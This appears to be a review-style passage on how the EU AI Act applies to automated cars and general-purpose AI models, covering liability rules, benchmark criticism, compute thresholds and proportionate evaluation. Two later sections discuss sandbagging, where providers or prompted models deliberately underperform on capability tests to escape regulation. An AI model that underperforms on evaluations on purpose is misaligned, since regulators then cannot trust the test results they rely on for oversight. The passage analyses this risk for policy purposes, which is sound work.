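The European Commission's April 2021 proposal for the AI Act already linked its requirements to vehicle law, and the final Act, in force since August 2024, keeps that link. The Act's requirements for high-risk systems do not bind carmakers directly, but apply through the detailed technical rules that the Commission adopts under type-approval law. Fernández Llorca and his co-authors wrote in 2025 that those rules must incorporate the requirements, but the Act only obliges the Commission to take them into account. How much of the AI Act applies to a car therefore depends on how the Commission writes and amends these rules.

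It also depends on which parts of a car count as "safety components". Under the Act, a component qualifies if it fulfils a safety function or if its failure endangers people or property. EU machinery law adds that the machine must be able to work without the component, as it can without an emergency stop. Fernández Llorca and his co-authors pointed out that this condition does not suit driverless cars, where nearly every AI system that matters for safety is also essential for driving. On a plain reading, the AI Act's definition already covers a pedestrian detector, because its failure could kill someone. Other cases are less obvious among the more than 30,000 parts of an average car, and the review calls for a clear definition of which AI systems count. The 2022 brief had stated more firmly that the AI systems of autonomous vehicles "are clearly used as safety components".

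### Proving a defect

Approval reduces the number of accidents but does not prevent them all. People seeking compensation from a manufacturer have traditionally had to prove that the product was defective or the manufacturer was at fault, and that this caused the harm. In 2021 Fernández Llorca and Gómez argued that a victim of a driverless car would need the expertise of a professional auditor to prove this, at great expense. They thought that shifting the burden of proof to the manufacturer would help victims.

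Fernández-Llorca, Charisi and colleagues (2023) worked with the Commission's justice department to extend the argument beyond cars in *Liability regimes in the age of AI*, published in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research*. The paper uses three invented cases, involving cleaning robots, delivery drones and robots in education, to show why the properties that make AI risky also make causation hard to prove. Invented cases can show that such a difficulty is possible, but not how often it causes real claims to fail.

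The same reasoning applies if a driverless car travelling at 30 km/h hits a pedestrian in a patterned coat at the crossing. The detector may have missed her, or it may have detected her but the prediction software predicted that she would wait. The planner or the brakes may also have failed. She needs the car's records to find out, but the car may not have kept the relevant images, because its sensors produce between 1.4 and 19 terabytes an hour, by one estimate in the 2021 report.

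Even if the images exist and show that the detector missed her, she still has to prove a defect. The manufacturer can reply that every detector misses some people and that this one met the required standard. Her expert cannot point to a faulty line of code, because the detector learned from examples. An update since the accident may also have changed the detector's behaviour.

Causation is a further obstacle for the pedestrian. A car braking at 5 m/s² from 30 km/h needs about 7 m to stop, so if she stepped out 5 m in front of it, even a perfect detector would not have prevented the collision. She must therefore also establish where she was when the car could first have detected her.

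An injured pedestrian would usually claim from the vehicle's insurer, which EU law requires to compensate victims promptly. The insurer could then claim against the manufacturer and would face the same problems of proof, though with more money and expertise. People injured by a cleaning robot or a drone may have no such insurer, so cleaning robots and drones are better examples of the problem than cars.

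The Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in September 2022. Under certain conditions, courts would have presumed a causal link unless the defendant rebutted it. The Future of Life Institute (2023), a campaign group on the risks of technology, explained that this was less than a full reversal of the burden of proof, which would have required the victim to prove nothing. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so that October.

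The revised Product Liability Directive, (EU) 2024/2853, did become law and addresses much of the same difficulty. It treats software as a product. A court can order a manufacturer to disclose evidence and must presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses. Where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant has to show only that a defect or a causal link is likely, and the manufacturer can then try to disprove it. The pedestrian would no longer have to explain exactly how the detector failed, though she would still need some evidence that it did. The new rules cover only products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, so claims over older cars will still fall under the 1985 directive.

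## Reviews and methods for testing AI models under the AI Act

Anyone assessing a general-purpose AI model must first decide what to test, because the same model can write software, answer medical questions and summarise contracts. A car has one main task, and authorities have decades of experience in testing how well it performs. Fernández Llorca came to the problem of testing general-purpose AI partly through two papers on the wording of the AI Act, both based on drafts that the EU institutions were still negotiating.

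In *The role of explainable AI in the context of the AI Act* (2023), Panigutti, Hamon and nine colleagues, including Fernández Llorca as fourth author, examined a dispute over high-risk systems whose workings people cannot follow. Some commentators thought developers would have to replace these systems with transparent models, while others thought techniques for explaining a model's output might help with compliance. The team found that the draft Act required transparency and human oversight but gave no technical guidance on how to explain a model.

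In a 2024 paper on the Act's terminology, first author Fernández Llorca, Gómez and colleagues compared how the Commission, the Council and the Parliament used terms such as "AI system" and "general purpose AI system". They also considered "foundation model", a common name for a large model that developers adapt to many purposes. They concluded that foundation models are best defined by their general-purpose capabilities, measured with standardised evaluations.

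### What the Act requires of general-purpose models

The Act's chapter on general-purpose models has applied since 2 August 2025. In general, providers must keep technical documentation, give information about their model to the companies that build on it, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. If the model poses systemic risk, the provider must also notify the Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and ensure cybersecurity.

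Under Article 51 of the EU AI Act, a model belongs in this stricter class if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Commission can also decide to place a model in this class using the criteria in *Annex XIII* of the Act, which include the model's size, training data and number of users.

The law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations, a computer's basic arithmetic steps. A common rule of thumb estimates the number of operations as six times the number of parameters (the values a model learns) times the number of word fragments in the training data. By that estimate, training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion fragments takes 9 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, just below the threshold. Training it on 17 trillion fragments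 would exceed the threshold.

Under Recital 111 of the EU AI Act, benchmarks should supplement this threshold and be "strong predictors" of a model's generality, capabilities and systemic risk.

### A review of benchmark criticism

There is plenty of reason to doubt that benchmarks meet this standard. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) reviews about 100 publications from 2014 to 2024 that criticise benchmarks. All seven authors worked at the JRC, and Fernández Llorca was listed last.

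They started from well-cited critiques instead of searching databases by keyword. They then went through the works each critique cited and the later works that cited it, and kept those mainly about the shortcomings of benchmarks. By default, they left out papers that introduced a new benchmark. This method finds many kinds of criticism well, but it favours critical work, and a study showing that benchmarks are reliable would probably not have qualified. The review can therefore show that a problem exists, but not how common it is.

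Eriksson and colleagues describe nine overlapping problems with benchmarks. Researchers often collect and document test data carelessly. Many benchmarks do not measure what they are supposed to measure. Their makers build in cultural assumptions and neglect what users need. Most tests cover English text in a single session, with little on images, sound or how people interact with a model. Companies use scores for marketing, which discourages self-criticism. Developers can game the tests. Some benchmarks become standard because researchers keep citing them, whether or not they suit the purpose. Models improve so fast that tests stop distinguishing between them. Finally, researchers cannot write tests for dangers they have not foreseen.

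The review cites work by Reuel and colleagues, who found that only four of 24 leading language-model benchmarks supplied scripts to reproduce the results, and no more than ten involved repeated evaluations or reported statistical significance. In 2023, Narayanan and Kapoor gave OpenAI's GPT-4 problems from a programming-contest site. It regularly solved easy problems added before 5 September 2021 but none added later, which suggests that it had memorised the earlier ones.

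A model can also score well for the wrong reason. One model that seemed to recognise collapsed lungs in X-rays had learned to spot the chest drains that doctors use to treat them. When researchers removed the images with drains, its performance fell by more than 20%. A car tuned to brake for a standard dummy would have the same weakness.

A high score from a single run can also hide how often a model will fail in use. If a model is right 97% of the time and its errors are independent, it will be right five times in a row only 86% of the time. This matters to a regulator because a popular model answers similar questions many times a day.

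Eriksson and colleagues conclude that policymakers cannot yet rely mainly on benchmarks for the assurances they want. They ask for a standard way of judging which benchmarks to trust, not for the benchmarks themselves to be standardised. They do not provide such a method, and they leave remedies to later work. They also warn regulators against relying on citation counts, although they started from well-cited papers themselves.

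### Six studies by outside experts

In October 2025, the Joint Research Centre published six external studies on how to classify general-purpose models under the Act. The authors came from a pool of 15 experts that the centre ran with the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises these models. Fernández Llorca edited all six studies with Gómez, and a third JRC colleague joined them on three. He is not an author of any of them, and the editors' note attributes the opinions to the authors alone.

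The series followed a preliminary 2024 JRC report that Fernández Llorca co-wrote with José Hernández-Orallo, Jaime Sevilla and Gómez. The report concluded that the subject needed more scientific work. Hernández-Orallo later co-wrote two of the external studies and Sevilla co-wrote one, so some of the experts already knew the JRC's thinking.

*A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation* (Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) proposes testing four abilities to determine whether a model is general-purpose: attention and search, comprehension and expression, learning and abstraction, and quantitative and logical reasoning. It compares several ways of combining the scores but does not choose a formula or a threshold. Whether a model with one serious weakness counts as general-purpose depends on how heavily the formula penalises that weakness. For example, a model that scores 0.9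 on three abilities and 0.1 on the fourth has an arithmetic mean of 0.70, a geometric mean of 0.52 and a harmonic mean of 0.30.

In *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025), the same four researchers consider when a modified model becomes a new one with its own obligations. They suggest comparing the answers or abilities of the two versions, or estimating the change from the amount of extra training, which takes fewer resources. They again set no threshold, and write that no objective dividing line exists.

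The other four studies concern systemic risk. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) defend using training computation as a threshold because a provider can estimate it before building the model and outsiders can check it. They would use it only to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models. They concede that it has become a weaker guide to capability, since developers now improve models in other ways, such as letting them compute for longer before they answer.

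Röttger, Hovy and colleagues (2025), in *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, look instead at how many people use a model directly. A chatbot with a slight political bias may barely affect one person but could shift public opinion if millions use it, even if it is far from the most capable model. The authors think such harms are less severe than those from the most capable models, but almost certainly already occurring. They propose that larger providers report monthly user numbers for each model. Download counts do not show how many people use a model, and survey respondents often do not know which model they are using.

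### Turning benchmark scores into a legal category

In *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*, Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025) propose using benchmarks to decide which models match the most advanced ones. They suggest a set of six: MMLU-Pro (questions from many subjects), GPQA-diamond (very hard questions), the top level of MATH, HumanEval (programming), and parts of two benchmarks in which models carry out longer software and machine-learning tasks.

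Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. Principal component analysis, a statistical method, finds the weighted sum of scores that captures as much as possible of this shared variation, which Hobbhahn and colleagues interpret as general capability. From the first four benchmarks and more than 30 models, they obtained:

*S* = 2.60*M* + 3.27*G* + 2.30*T* + 1.98*H* − 5.25

Here *M*, *G*, *T* and *H* are a model's scores, between 0 and 1, on MMLU-Pro, GPQA-diamond, MATH and HumanEval. The authority chooses a reference model, and any model with at least the same total has high-impact capabilities. In the example the reference is GPT-4o, with a total of 0.99. A provider can stop testing if its model scores below 65% on MMLU-Pro, or below 40% on GPQA-diamond and below 45% on MATH.

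A hypothetical model that scores 70%, 45%, 50% and 85% passes both filters, but its total is 0.87, below the line. Four more percentage points on GPQA-diamond, or eight of its 198 questions, would raise the total to just over 1.00 and put the model in the high-impact class. The standard error of a 45% score on that many questions is about 3.5 points, so another equally hard set of questions could easily have changed the classification. Hobbhahn and colleagues found the method robust to leaving out individual benchmarks and models, but that does not settle how to classify models close to the line.

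The proposal addresses several of the review's criticisms. It specifies how to run each test and averages three runs for most of the question sets. It would retire a benchmark once the three best models come within one percentage point of the maximum, and update the basket and the threshold every six months. By late 2026, GPT-4o is far behind the best models, so the updates are necessary.

The proposal remains open to other criticisms. Hobbhahn and colleagues refer readers to the review, yet suggest more than 100 citations as a simple sign that a benchmark is generally accepted. They concede that such signs can be arbitrary. They include HumanEval although they suspect the best models have already saturated it. They also want the questions to be public so that providers can test their own models, but public questions are easier for models to memorise. The regulator could add hidden questions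 but would not have to.

Providers might also deliberately make a model underperform to avoid regulation, which researchers call sandbagging. The proposal would forbid training on the test questions. It also relies partly on providers' concern for their reputation, because a low score makes a product look weak. That concern is a reasonable deterrent against a large drop in score, but a weaker one for a provider that needs only eight more wrong answers to avoid regulation.

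Some of the review's objections matter less under the Act because it defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with other models. A benchmark can rank models usefully by capability even if it does not measure exactly the ability it is named after, although the ranking does not show how dangerous a model is. Hobbhahn and colleagues cite evidence that rankings of machine-learning methods carry over between benchmarks.

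Vanschoren (2025), in *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, proposes two grounds for classifying a model as a systemic risk: high general capability, and harmful behaviour in safety tests, for example on cyberattacks or biological weapons. To limit costs, he would screen models for capability first. Weaker models would usually skip the detailed safety tests unless they showed warning signs of manipulation or loss of human control, or were intended for sensitive fields. A mediocre model that was good at helping with cyberattacks could therefore go untested, even though Vanschoren introduced the safety tests to catch such models.

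### How much testing a regulator may demand

Better tests usually cost more, and the EU law principle of proportionality limits the burden that an authority can impose. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (Mougan, Morlock and colleagues, 2026) applies this principle to tests of general-purpose models. The three-page article in *Science* grew out of workshops held by the AI Office. Fernández Llorca is one of its 22 authors, who write in a personal capacity. Nine of the others worked at the AI Office, whose powers the principle would restrict.

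Under EU law, a required measure must be suitable, necessary and balanced. Mougan and colleagues consider a test suitable if it gives at least a minimum amount of information about the relevant risk. They judge this by whether the test resembles real conditions, can detect meaningful changes in performance, relates closely to the risk and follows sound measurement practice.

A test is necessary if no other test gives at least as much information with less burden. Burden includes money, computing power, staff time and intrusion, such as access to sensitive parts of the model. A test is balanced if its burden does not clearly outweigh its benefit, which depends on how risky the model seems and how large the provider is. Constraints the provider imposed on itself count for less.

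The table illustrates the steps with invented tests and scores. Information and burden each range from 0 to 100, and the minimum for suitability is 30.

| Invented test | Information | Burden | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice quiz | 20 | 5 | Unsuitable |
| Simplified hacking task | 40 | 15 | Suitable and necessary |
| Written expert assessment | 35 | 30 | Unnecessary |
| Realistic hacking tasks with tools | 70 | 45 | Suitable and necessary |
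| Month-long exercise on a copy of a company network | 75 | 95 | Suitable and necessary, but perhaps unbalanced |

The quiz gives too little information. The expert assessment gives enough, but the simplified hacking task gives more at half the burden. The month-long exercise gives more information than anything else in the table, so it passes the second step. The regulator must then decide whether five extra points of information justify more than twice the burden of the realistic tasks. That might be reasonable for a model with serious warning signs but excessive for others.

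Measurement error can change the result. If the information scores are uncertain by five points, the regulator may treat the realistic tasks and the month-long exercise as equally informative and reject the exercise as unnecessary. A single number also cannot represent how informative a test is, because a test may reveal a lot about one aspect of a risk and little about another.

Mougan and colleagues suggest starting with tests that need few resources and moving to ones that need more if the results are unclear or worrying. In their cybersecurity example, the first test points the model to the vulnerable code. A model that fails even with this help is unlikely to succeed in a real attack. A model that passes goes on to more realistic tests.

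Suppose that 100 of 1,000 models could help an attacker, and that 1 of these fails the low-cost test, along with 540 of the 900 harmless models. Only 1 of the 541 models that fail is dangerous. Of the 459 that pass, 99 are dangerous, or about 22%, so a pass justifies further testing but does not establish that a model is dangerous.

This reasoning holds only if models perform as well as they can. If developers had trained 20 more of the dangerous models to fail on purpose, 21 of the 561 models that failed would be dangerous, or about 1 in 27. This is a realistic possibility, since researchers in a 2024 study cited by the benchmark review prompted leading models to do badly on tests of dangerous capabilities while performing normally on other tests. Mougan and colleagues do not discuss deliberate underperformance, though it would most undermine the least resource-intensive stage of their procedure.

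They acknowledge that nobody has established how much information makes a test suitable, or how to tell when two tests are equally effective. They also call for research into making tests cheaper and less intrusive without losing information. Until these problems are solved, they write, the final choice rests on a value judgement informed by science. Regulators can use the article to decide the order in which to ask questions, and providers can find some grounds for objection in it, but neither can use it to calculate which tests the law allows.

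### Objections from industry and policy researchers

Critics of the Act have raised objections that also apply to these proposals, though not always in response to them. *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, a position paper in the German parliament's lobby register, argues that relying fully on benchmarks lacks legal certainty because models reach top scores on them and developers replace them so quickly. It supports using training computation as an imperfect measure for now, with capability tests as an option. Legal uncertainty is a serious problem for Hobbhahn and colleagues' proposal because, although six-monthly updates keep the threshold current, a provider starting a long training run cannot know which threshold will apply when the run ends.

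Tech Policy Press' *A False Confidence in the EU AI Act* makes the broader criticism that the harms of such models depend on unpredictable interactions with society, so conventional risk assessment can give regulators false confidence. The benchmark review makes much the same point about unforeseen dangers. This is a reason not to treat a good test result as proof of safety, but a weaker reason not to test, since a bad result can still reveal a real problem.

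CERRE (2025), a Brussels think tank on regulation, points out that AI agents, which carry out changing tasks on their own, do not fit neatly into either the Act's high-risk category or its general-purpose category. Much of their risk depends on how a company deploys them. Mougan and colleagues require a suitable test to account for how people access a model and which platforms it is part of. A provider can do this for its own products, but it cannot test in advance every tool and permission that customers will later give an agent.
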